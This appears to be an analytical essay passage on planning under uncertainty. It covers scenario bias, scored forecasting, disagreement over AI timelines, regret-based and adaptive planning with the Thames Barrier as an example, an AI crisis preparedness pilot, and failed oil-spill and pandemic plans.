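### When the odds add up to more than 100 per cent

Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from a range of experts and checking how they turned out. The best forecasters were open-minded and willing to argue against themselves. But CXO Advisory, in a summary of Tetlock's results, notes that open-minded people can become confused by considering many possibilities and give them probabilities that add up to more than one, which is a mistake when exactly one of them will happen.

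Detailed scenarios encourage people to overestimate probabilities in two ways. First, each added detail makes a story more vivid but can only make it less probable. A story with four independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance, has a 24 per cent chance of coming true, yet people often judge it by how well the steps fit together. Rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts is known as the conjunction fallacy. Second, when people judge several scenarios separately, they tend to assign each a slightly too high probability, and these errors add up.

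Small errors of this kind can reverse a decision. The £1 billion standby scheme is worth having if the chance of the £20 billion loss is above 5 per cent. Suppose an official puts the chance at 4 per cent, leaving a 96 per cent chance of no loss, and rejects the scheme. The official then reads three scenarios that end in the loss, one through cheap AI, one through a monopoly supplier and one through a recession in which employers replace staff. Judging each separately, the official estimates their chances at 3, 3 and 2 per cent. These add up to 8 per cent, and with "no loss" still at 96 the total is 104. Scaling everything back to 100 leaves the loss at 7.7 per cent, so the scheme now looks worthwhile.

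The official may have been right to raise the figure, since 4 per cent may have been too low if the possibility of a monopoly had never come up before. But the new figure would look the same whether it reflected a real discovery or an inflated probability, and the only hint of a mistake is that the probabilities add up to 104 per cent.

Schoemaker thought planners could use people's bias toward believing detailed stories to counteract a manager's overconfidence in one future. Describing the alternatives in detail would make them more believable. This may help a manager who has considered only one future, but an official who already takes several seriously doesn't need the correction, and nobody knows how to adjust its strength.

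People with something to sell can exploit the same effect. Balarezo and Nielsen describe a 2002 experiment by Sedor, in which financial analysts made more optimistic forecasts for a company with disappointing results when its managers presented their plans as scenarios.

### Joining scenarios to scored forecasts

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021; first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020) proposes combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners use scenarios to identify futures that deserve attention, and forecasters then estimate how likely those futures are. Few scenarios are precise enough to forecast directly, so planners break them into clusters of narrower questions with deadlines. The answers help show which future is arriving, as *Strategic Foresight* (Treasurers Roundtable, 2021) explains.

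A more detailed version comes from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, set out five steps:

1. Planners agree on the topic, the period and the people who will use the results.
2. They write scenarios, break each one into its driving forces and observable signals, and turn the signals into questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful to a decision.
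3. They arrange these questions on a map that links each to its signal and driving force.
4. As forecasts come in, they feed the probabilities and the reasoning back into the scenarios, and they reconsider a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions.
5. They brief policymakers in time for the next planning cycle, and begin again.

A finance ministry could apply this to a scenario in which AI replaces most clerks. It could, for example, forecast now whether the number of payroll clerks in Britain will fall by more than 10 per cent by the end of 2028, update the forecast every month and score it when the figures appear.

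Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The penalty for confident mistakes gives forecasters a reason to avoid overconfidence and inflated probabilities.

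In an experiment, a little training in scenarios improved these scores. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or none. Each course took about 45 minutes. Forecasters in scenario training learned to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid overpredicting change and giving probabilities that add up to more than one. Those in probability training learned to consider how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

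Across 85 questions in the first year, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were more accurate still. The differences were small. Among people working alone, the average error score for first-week forecasts was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The researchers kept only the probability course in the second year. Because the scenario course also included warnings about probability, it is unclear how much of its benefit came from imagining futures.

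The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, far shorter than the planning period for a transformative technology. Scores are also a weak check on forecasts of rare events. If the true chance is 4 per cent, a forecaster who always says 8 per cent scores only 0.0032 worse on average than one who always says 4. It would take nearly 400 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. A ministry can therefore use scored forecasts to check whether the number of clerks is falling as a scenario assumed, but not to determine whether the standby scheme was worth £1 billion.

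### Do companies that plan do better?

Balarezo and Nielsen found only two studies that tested whether scenario planning improves an organization's performance. In one, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) examined two British industries and found that using scenarios was associated with faster growth and higher profitability. Balarezo and Nielsen call these results "tenuous at best" because the sample was small and the study did not control for other influences. They add that firms that used scenarios did worse on some non-financial measures. Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may have been more likely to use scenarios in the first place. The other study, by Visser and Chermack (2009), relied on interviews with managers at nine companies, who judged the benefits themselves.

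Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) report a more impressive figure in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*: firms that were well prepared for the future in 2008 were 33 per cent more profitable than average in 2015. Of the 467 firms they invited, 135 replied and 83 gave usable answers. Profit data were available for only 70 of these, so the 33 per cent figure is based on 70 firms.

A manager at each firm answered 35 questions about its foresight practices and ten about how complex and changeable its market was. Rohrbeck and Kum called a firm "vigilant" if its practices matched its needs. Firms that did too little were "vulnerable" or "in danger", and those that did more than they needed were "neurotic". Vigilant firms averaged 16 per cent profitability in 2015, compared with 12 per cent for the whole sample and about 10 per cent for the other firms.

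The vigilant group was small. In one analysis a single firm makes up 5 per cent of it, which implies about 20 firms. Rohrbeck and Kum treat any difference above 15 per cent as significant, regardless of the number of firms or how much their profits vary. The paper gives average profitability but not the spread around it. If firms typically differ from their group's average by 10 percentage points, a six-point gap between 20 firms and 50 others is about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. If the typical difference is 20 points, the same gap is only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be luck.

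Rohrbeck and Kum checked for reverse causation by comparing preparedness and profits within 2008. The most profitable firms were, on average, less well prepared than the least profitable, which counts against the idea that rich firms simply buy more foresight. But less profitable firms have more room to rise, and some would have recovered anyway. This weakens the study's finding that 40 per cent of vigilant firms moved up a performance class, compared with only 9 per cent of the others. The survey also took place in the autumn of 2008, during the financial crisis, when one year's results were a poor guide to a firm's normal position.

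Recovery alone does not explain why the vigilant firms finished above average, but good management might. It could produce both careful foresight and high profits, and the study did not measure it separately. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend larger samples that account for past performance and research spending.

Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with scenarios. The questionnaire covers how widely a firm scans for trends, how well connected its foresight staff are and whether people challenge basic assumptions. None of the questions mentions scenarios, so a firm could score highly without writing one. More foresight was also not always better. Neurotic firms were as unprofitable as vulnerable ones, and their market value fell by 6 per cent over the seven years while the sample's average rose by 25 per cent.

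Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran scenario planning projects of about four months in four organizations. They asked 42 participants, before and after, how quickly their organization could recognize and respond to change. None of the four measures of agility changed significantly. The study had no comparison group and slightly fewer than the 45 participants needed, but the average changes were only about a tenth of a point or less on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants completed the second survey at the end of the last workshop, before their organizations could have acted on anything they had learned. The result is evidence against an immediate change in how people see their organization, but it is little evidence about how the organization will respond to a shock years later.

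Better tests of scenario planning are possible. *Evaluating effects of scenario planning*, a book chapter that draws on medical research, proposes 13 ways to study the method. For example, a government with 40 regional offices could randomly choose 20 to hold scenario workshops this year, then compare all 40 offices' budgets the next year, including how much money each had kept uncommitted and how many projects it could still cancel. One trial would not be enough because workshops differ. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, 2022) distinguishes repeating an experiment exactly from testing the same idea in another form, and argues that experiments can still be valuable in this field.

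For now, the evidence supports a modest use of scenarios. Experts revise their advice after working through them and probably become somewhat more willing to keep options open, but nobody has shown that scenarios make organizations more successful. A finance ministry can reasonably spend a few days of officials' time on a scenario exercise, but it needs better grounds than a persuasive scenario before paying for an expensive standby programme.

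## How can planners choose when they disagree about dates and odds?

A finance ministry deciding whether to pay for an expensive standby programme would like to know when AI will be able to replace office workers. Forecasters' answers to such questions range from next year to the next century, and some of those who follow the subject most closely changed their forecasts by a year or more in autumn 2026. Officials who cannot resolve this disagreement can still look for a plan that most of them would accept.

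### Forecasts that differ by decades

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the median had been 2060. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues, who review these forecasts, interpret full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain part of the 69-year gap. But they report that reframing a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

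Definitions affect what people recommend as well as what they predict. In crisis exercises in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Officials arguing about dates should therefore check that they mean the same event.

Other methods give earlier dates. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Another approach estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match some reference point, usually the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known of this type, gave a median of about 2050, and analysts who later updated its trends got about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in such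 inputs can move the result by decades.

Sarma and colleagues rank the available signals by robustness, meaning how consistent and independent they are. They give the top rating to growth in the computing power used for training, to capital investment and to the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. They give the lowest rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact, the two things a finance ministry most wants to know. The top ratings may be too generous. The companies that invest most in AI also make some of the boldest forecasts, as the review acknowledges, so their spending only weakly confirms what they say.

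The record of past predictions is poor. An analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters can also be too cautious. In 2025 a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter put it at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that by the autumn of 2026 an AI had solved one in 88 hours. This was about fourteen years before the deadline, though one result cannot show which forecasters were well calibrated.

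### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates all coding and then surpasses human experts at everything during 2027. In the group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

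In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, pushed his date for AGI back from about 2027 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

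*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) includes a method based on "uplift", the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But he treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, and starting there takes almost nine doublings, which gives the spring of 2030. Two people who agree on the doubling time and the required uplift can therefore get dates about two years apart because they disagree about current uplift.

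In November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. METR's estimate covered only one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The revision may well be right, but a ministry that had tied its budget to the August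 date would have had to reopen that budget within three months.

Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The futurist Ramez Naam had argued the sceptical side in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

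In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They differ mainly over a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, with little extra computing power or data. Kokotajlo thinks this loop would probably accelerate progress a great deal, but Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak. Both say the world needs a workable plan in either case.

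### Should everyone just plan for the early date?

Sarma and colleagues argue for preparing early because preparing too late could be disastrous, while governments that prepare too early merely have their experts and testing capacity some years before they need them.

One argument against early precautions is that mistaken ones can do harm. Premature rules could block open-source development, which would concentrate power in a few companies. They could also cripple AI tools that people use to defend against attacks.

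Both arguments can be correct because they are largely about different policies: the first is about the cost of hiring experts, and the second is about the harm from restricting a technology. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend matching the response to the domain. They advise basing security policies on the shorter plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building a testing system too soon. Payments to workers, in their view, can wait until effects are measurable. They acknowledge that much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest timelines, which some heads of AI companies believe, are right.

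### A worked example

Suppose a ministry can wait, build modest capacity or prepare fully, and the technology may arrive early, late or never. The table gives invented costs in billions of pounds, including preparation and any damage. The numbers in brackets are regrets, which measure how much more each option costs than the cheapest option for that future.

| Option | Arrives early | Arrives late | Never arrives | Largest regret |
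|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (80) | 20 (5) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Build modest capacity | 40 (20) | 15 (0) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Prepare fully | 20 (0) | 25 (10) | 30 (30) | 30 |

Modest capacity has the smallest worst-case regret, so a ministry that wants to avoid a large mistake would choose it, even though it is the cheapest option in only one of the three futures.

The ministry can also work out what it would have to believe to choose differently. Let *p* be the chance of an early arrival, and suppose for now that "late" and "never" are equally likely. The expected costs are then:

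- waiting: 10 + 90*p*
- modest capacity: 10 + 30*p*
- full preparation: 27.5 − 7.5*p*

Modest capacity beats waiting whenever *p* is above zero, and it beats full preparation until *p* reaches 17.5 ÷ 37.5, or about 47 per cent. An adviser who puts the chance of an early arrival at 2 per cent and another who puts it at 45 per cent can therefore recommend the same plan without first agreeing on a number.

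Planners with a wide range of views can still agree on modest capacity, but confident sceptics and confident believers can both reasonably reject it. If the technology is certain to arrive eventually, full preparation becomes the cheapest option once *p* passes 33 per cent. If it will come early or not at all, the threshold is 56 per cent, and planners who put *p* below about 8 per cent would do better to wait.

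Kokotajlo and Erdil would probably choose differently. If "early" means an intelligence explosion before 2029 and the remaining probability is split equally, modest capacity costs £16 billion and full preparation £26 billion at Erdil's figure of 20 per cent. At 55 per cent, a figure consistent with Kokotajlo's view, modest capacity costs £26.5 billion and full preparation £23.4 billion. By their own estimates, Kokotajlo would lose about £3 billion by accepting modest capacity and Erdil would lose £10 billion by accepting full preparation, so a ministry that had to satisfy both would have a reason to start with modest capacity.

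### How regret can mislead

When planners rank options by their largest regret, adding an option nobody wants can change the winner. Suppose an official proposes a crash programme that would cost £5 billion if the technology arrives early, £40 billion if it arrives late and £60 billion if it never arrives. Its largest regret is £60 billion, so the ministry rejects it. But including it in the comparison lowers the best achievable cost if the technology arrives early from £20 billion to £5 billion. This raises the largest regret of modest capacity from £20 billion to £35 billion, while that of full preparation stays at £30 billion. Full preparation now wins, although neither plan nor the world has changed. Anyone who wants full preparation could therefore help their case by proposing something more extreme.

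Adding a future can have the same effect. Without the crash programme, planners might instead add a future in which the technology arrives early and all at once, overwhelming a modest capacity. In that future, waiting would cost 120, modest capacity 90 and full preparation 50. The largest regret of modest capacity becomes 40, and full preparation wins again, however unlikely the new future is. Under expected cost, a rejected option cannot affect the comparison between the other two, and a future with a 1 per cent chance affects it very little.

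A ministry should therefore use the regret table to find out where each plan fails. It should be wary of any choice that depends on one option or one future added late.

### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve more than three futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a way of handling thousands in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and they and others developed it into robust decision making. It works as follows:

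1. The people involved list the options, the uncertain factors, the measures of success and a model that connects them. For a tax plan, the uncertain factors might include the pace of automation and the share of AI profits that goes abroad.
2. A computer runs every option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. Analysts compare the regrets and pick a candidate that does acceptably well across most of the combinations.
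4. They search for the conditions under which the candidate fails. A statistical program looks for a short description that covers most of the failures, for example "wages fall quickly and most of the profits go abroad".
5. They change the plan to protect against those conditions and run it again. When they can improve it no further, they show the decision-makers the remaining weaknesses and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to justify a different choice.

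In ordinary scenario planning, a team writes the futures first and then tests the plan. Here the team finds the important scenarios by looking at where the plan fails, so each one bears directly on the decision. The team considers probability only at the end, in a form that people can discuss without a precise forecast. In a demonstration on economic growth and pollution over a century, the strategy that held up best set a near-term target that governments could relax if meeting it proved too expensive.

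The drawback of this method is that its results depend on the model. Engineers understand fairly well how a reservoir fills, but economists disagree about how wages would respond to cheap AI, and running one model a thousand times repeats its mistakes in every run. A ministry could run several rival models, at greater cost, but it would still miss any mechanism that none of them included.

### Assumption-based planning

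James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method that needs no computer. It was made for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the assumption behind most of the army's plans had just stopped being true. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

Planners first write down the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones. They then pick out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime). For each of these, they choose signposts, which are early signs that the assumption is weakening. They also design shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

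British fiscal plans, for instance, assume that labour's share of national income will hold steady. A signpost might be two years of falling wages in occupations that use AI heavily. A shaping action could be a subsidy for employers who use AI to assist their staff, and a hedging action could be a draft law for taxing the profits of AI companies. Officials often confuse the last two, but only the draft law would help if the wage share collapsed despite the subsidy.

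Dewar's method takes little enough effort to use on almost any plan, but it depends on people noticing what they take for granted. It also gives no rule for how much to spend on each hedge.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed dynamic adaptive policy pathways in 2013, drawing on Dutch water management. Planners first identify the conditions, rather than the date, under which the present policy would stop meeting its goals. For example, a river wall might be too low once the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. They then use scenarios to estimate a range of dates, perhaps 2060 if the sea rises quickly and 2100 if it rises slowly. They do the same for every alternative and map which actions can follow which. They choose a first step that keeps good later options open, and set triggers for the next step early enough to leave time to carry it out. People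 who disagree about when the wall will become too low can then agree on what to build this decade.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012, is the best-known working example. The Thames Barrier has protected London from tidal floods since 1982, but as the sea rises it will eventually be too low and have to close too often. The agency planned for a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, and also tested its options against an extreme case in which the highest water levels rise by 2.7 metres. It chose to maintain and improve the existing defences first rather than build for the extreme case, and kept open several later options, including a new barrier further downstream.

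The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow, the condition of the defences and the number of times the barrier closes. Each major decision has to come early enough to leave time for design, approval and construction, which would take decades for a new barrier. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and does a fuller review every ten.

One indicator soon showed how hard a trigger can be to interpret. The barrier can close about 50 times a year before maintenance suffers, and in the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times. An automatic trigger might have started work on a replacement, even though exceptional river flows, rather than high tides, caused most of the closures. The first review left the main course of the plan unchanged.

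The ten-year review changed the plan considerably. The revised plan of 2023 requires higher river walls upstream of the barrier by 2050, fifteen years earlier than the original. It also sets 2040 as the deadline for choosing how to replace or upgrade the barrier, so that the new defences can be ready by 2070. An earlier deadline does not guarantee that the walls will be raised, however. Many walls along the Thames belong to private owners who have to maintain them, and the plan will face its hardest test when the large bills are due.

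So far the method has served its main purpose, which is to change the plan when the evidence changes. But the Thames suits the method unusually well. The sea rises by millimetres a year, gauges measure it directly, and the warning comes decades before the danger. An adaptive plan works only if the time between the warning and the harm is longer than the time needed to act. If a ministry needs two years to begin collecting a new tax and employers replace their clerks within one, a trigger based on job losses will come too late. The ministry would have to do the slow work now, by passing the law and building the collection system, and leave only the quick steps until the trigger is reached.

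### A trial run for AI crises

Defence planners often start from capabilities, the things they must be able to do, rather than from particular threats. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a pilot published in August, tried this approach on four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control over an AI system, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

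For each of the four kinds of crisis, the team chose three questions with two possible answers and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the questions were whether somebody intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Filling every combination for all four kinds would have produced 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so the team evidently left some combinations empty.

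The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each with an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, they judged whether a capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could substitute for it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. They had time to rate only 13 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one.

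They used the ratings to compare several decision rules. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it helps at least partly and does no severe harm. (This is looser than regret in the worked example because it doesn't compare the capability with the best alternative.) Other rules count a capability only if it has no downsides beyond money and effort, only if it has no substitute, or only in the worst scenarios. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the top two capabilities under nearly all of these rules.

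The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Under it, cutting off a deployed AI system came first, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 per cent. Coordination helped in almost every scenario but could rarely stop the crisis. A government that bought only the most widely useful capabilities could therefore be well organized but unable to stop a crisis.

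Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking is stable across the rules, governments could act before they agree on how much risk to accept. That stability is less impressive than it looks, because the rules overlap. They all use the same effectiveness scores, and any scenario that counts under the "money and effort" rule also counts under the "no-regret" rule. Only the "decisive" rule raises the standard for effectiveness, and it produced a different ranking.

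Two other results would be more useful to a planner if a larger study confirmed them. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government with half of them might be hardly better off than one with none. In the worked example, the modest, gradual approach was the best choice, and partial preparation provided much of the protection. If protection instead requires a nearly complete set of capabilities, that middle option may be the worst one.

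The numbers are illustrative, as the team says, because the same small group wrote the scenarios, chose the capabilities and did the rating. A full set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements. Planners can use the method to set a rough order of priority, but not to decide how much to spend or when.

### Do robust plans smuggle in probabilities?

Planners who decline to state probabilities may still be using them. In the worked example, removing the early-arrival scenario leaves waiting and modest capacity tied, each with a largest regret of 5. Whoever included that scenario in effect judged it likely enough to matter. This hidden use of probabilities is stronger when planners score a capability by the share of scenarios in which it helps, because every scenario then carries the same weight.

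The weights can be badly wrong. Of the 15 national scenarios the United States used for emergency planning in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues say that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their own library has a similar problem, because they kept the more severe scenario when several fitted one combination. They class seven of the scenarios, about a quarter, as existential. Reading the shares as odds would mislead an official who thinks such outcomes are far less likely than one in four.

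They acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the library becomes "the implicit weighting", and argue that explicit weights would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid. Choosing the scenarios by fixed, published questions lets outsiders see the bias but does not remove it, since another team would have asked other questions. A stronger check would be to have several teams build libraries independently and keep only the priorities that appear in all of them.

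The objection is therefore correct, and it is serious for any ranking that counts scenarios or takes the largest regret. It matters much less when planners calculate the probability at which their choice would change, as with the 47 per cent above, because they then use probabilities openly and need only a rough judgement. Advisers who disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 30 per cent can usually agree that it is below 47 per cent.

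This works best when the threshold is in the middle of the range. The threshold for the £1 billion standby scheme was 5 per cent, and advisers may be able to say whether they think the chance is above or below that. If the scheme would avert a loss of £10 trillion instead of £20 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and no forecaster has a track record of telling chances just above that from chances just below it. How much to spend against such a danger is then a political decision, and ministers should make it openly instead of leaving it to whoever picks the scenarios.

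## Why have emergency plans failed when they were needed?

A ministry can choose a sensible plan that nobody can carry out when the emergency comes. The oil industry in Alaska and the health departments of Britain and the United States all had plans for roughly the kind of disaster they later faced, and investigators have since examined many of those plans line by line.

### Oil spill plans

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some plans never had a chance of working. He calls them "fantasy documents" and argues that companies and governments use them as symbols of control, to reassure the public and themselves. The idea grew out of a research trip to Alaska. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls that the port of Valdez, where the trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends, had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a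 large oil spill.

Alyeska, the pipeline's operator, had a spill plan. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) compares it with what happened after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. State regulators had made Alyeska plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels, and the company devoted two pages to it. Alyeska expected to recover 50 per cent of the spilled oil from the water and another 15 per cent from the shore. Crews recovered roughly 14 per cent in total after the Exxon Valdez spill.

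Alyeska had assumed calm seas, good visibility, faultless communications and a five-knot wind, lighter than it had assumed for a spill one-fiftieth the size. It expected booms, the floating barriers that contain oil, to reach the ship within five hours. But workers had unloaded the boom from the only barge that could carry it, and crews did not surround the tanker with booms until about 35 hours after it ran aground. Only 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, were available, but an effective response needed nearly 500,000.

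Even the best-run crew could not have carried out the dispersant part of the plan, because it had less than 1 per cent of the chemical it needed. Anyone who compared the stock with the scenario could have known this before the accident. Clarke also doubts that any amount of boom could have held so large a slick, though this is a judgement, and some people blame the slow response instead of the plan because the sea stayed calm for the first two days.

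Clarke does not think greed fully explains the plan, because Alaska's environmental regulators had approved it. A Coast Guard admiral's first reaction to news of the spill was "That's impossible." The pipeline had run for 12 years without a catastrophic spill, and Alyeska had given its specialist response team other main duties. The planners may have believed what they wrote, so an outsider cannot tell from the text alone whether they only meant to reassure others. An outsider can still test such a plan by comparing its promises with the equipment in storage.

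BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico would also have failed that test. It listed equipment that could supposedly skim about 490,000 barrels of oil a day. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in April 2010, about 4.9 million barrels escaped in 87 days. The US government estimated that skimmers collected 3 per cent of the oil, or fewer than 2,000 barrels a day. Crews burned another 5 per cent and captured 17 per cent at the wellhead, largely with equipment that engineers adapted during the emergency.

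While BP's well was still flowing, Clarke predicted that the company would recover less than 20 per cent of the oil, as in every earlier spill on open water. He was right about the oil that reached the sea, but including the oil captured at the wellhead brings the total recovered to about 25 per cent. He suspected that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work at depth, but said he did not yet have the evidence.

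### Britain's influenza strategy

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country was ill prepared.

The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza. It assumed that half the population might fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people might die, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The strategy aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. It said that keeping a new virus out or stopping its spread would almost certainly be impossible, so healthy people were to carry on with normal life as far as possible. Nobody had planned a lockdown, and the Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people stayed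 at home.

Hallett writes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. But Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that preparing for the wrong virus was a smaller error than planning for the effects of a disaster instead of trying to prevent it.

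Hancock had a motive to blame the strategy, because Hallett holds him partly responsible for leaving it unexamined, but East Asia's experience supports him. Governments there believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure, and South Korea and Taiwan had built some of it. A British influenza plan with the same aim would have needed large-scale testing, tracing and isolation, which would also have helped against Covid-19. Still, the strategy's pessimism about halting influenza had some basis, because influenza usually passes from person to person faster than Covid-19 did in 2020, leaving less time to trace contacts.

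Britain had a separate programme for tracing and isolating people with rare, dangerous infections. It had eight specialist beds in England for airborne diseases, and public health officials expected a few hundred cases at most. No one had planned for a disease that was as dangerous as those but spread as widely as influenza. When one arrived, ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy and improvised.

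### What became of Alice and Cygnus

Officials had rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak four years before COVID-19. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, they worked through an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by another coronavirus. They agreed on 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing on South Korea's 2015 outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but never produced the briefing or planned for quarantine.

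In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparedness was "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and listed 22 detailed lessons. When the responsible committee of ministers met in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion, and the committee never met again. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to finish its work by early 2018. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and in June 2020, with the Covid-19 pandemic under way, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

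Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline even without Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Several witnesses blamed the operation, which took staff away from pandemic work, but the official in charge of civil contingencies had warned as early as August 2017 that the programme lacked resources.

Hancock said he had found it reassuring to hear about Cygnus and the board, because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". A committee can evidently reassure people in the same way as one of Clarke's documents. Unlike those documents, though, Cygnus had accurately shown that the plans were inadequate, and Hancock could have read this in the exercise report.

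One unfinished lesson concerned social care. The organisers' list included how much support the health service would need from social care if hospitals moved patients into care facilities to free beds. In October 2026 the Inquiry found that poor local government planning had contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on adult social care (Ford, 2026, *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry*). Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, had taken part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association did not obtain the Cygnus report until 2020, after another organisation went to court, and did not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place.

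### Britain's response to the Inquiry

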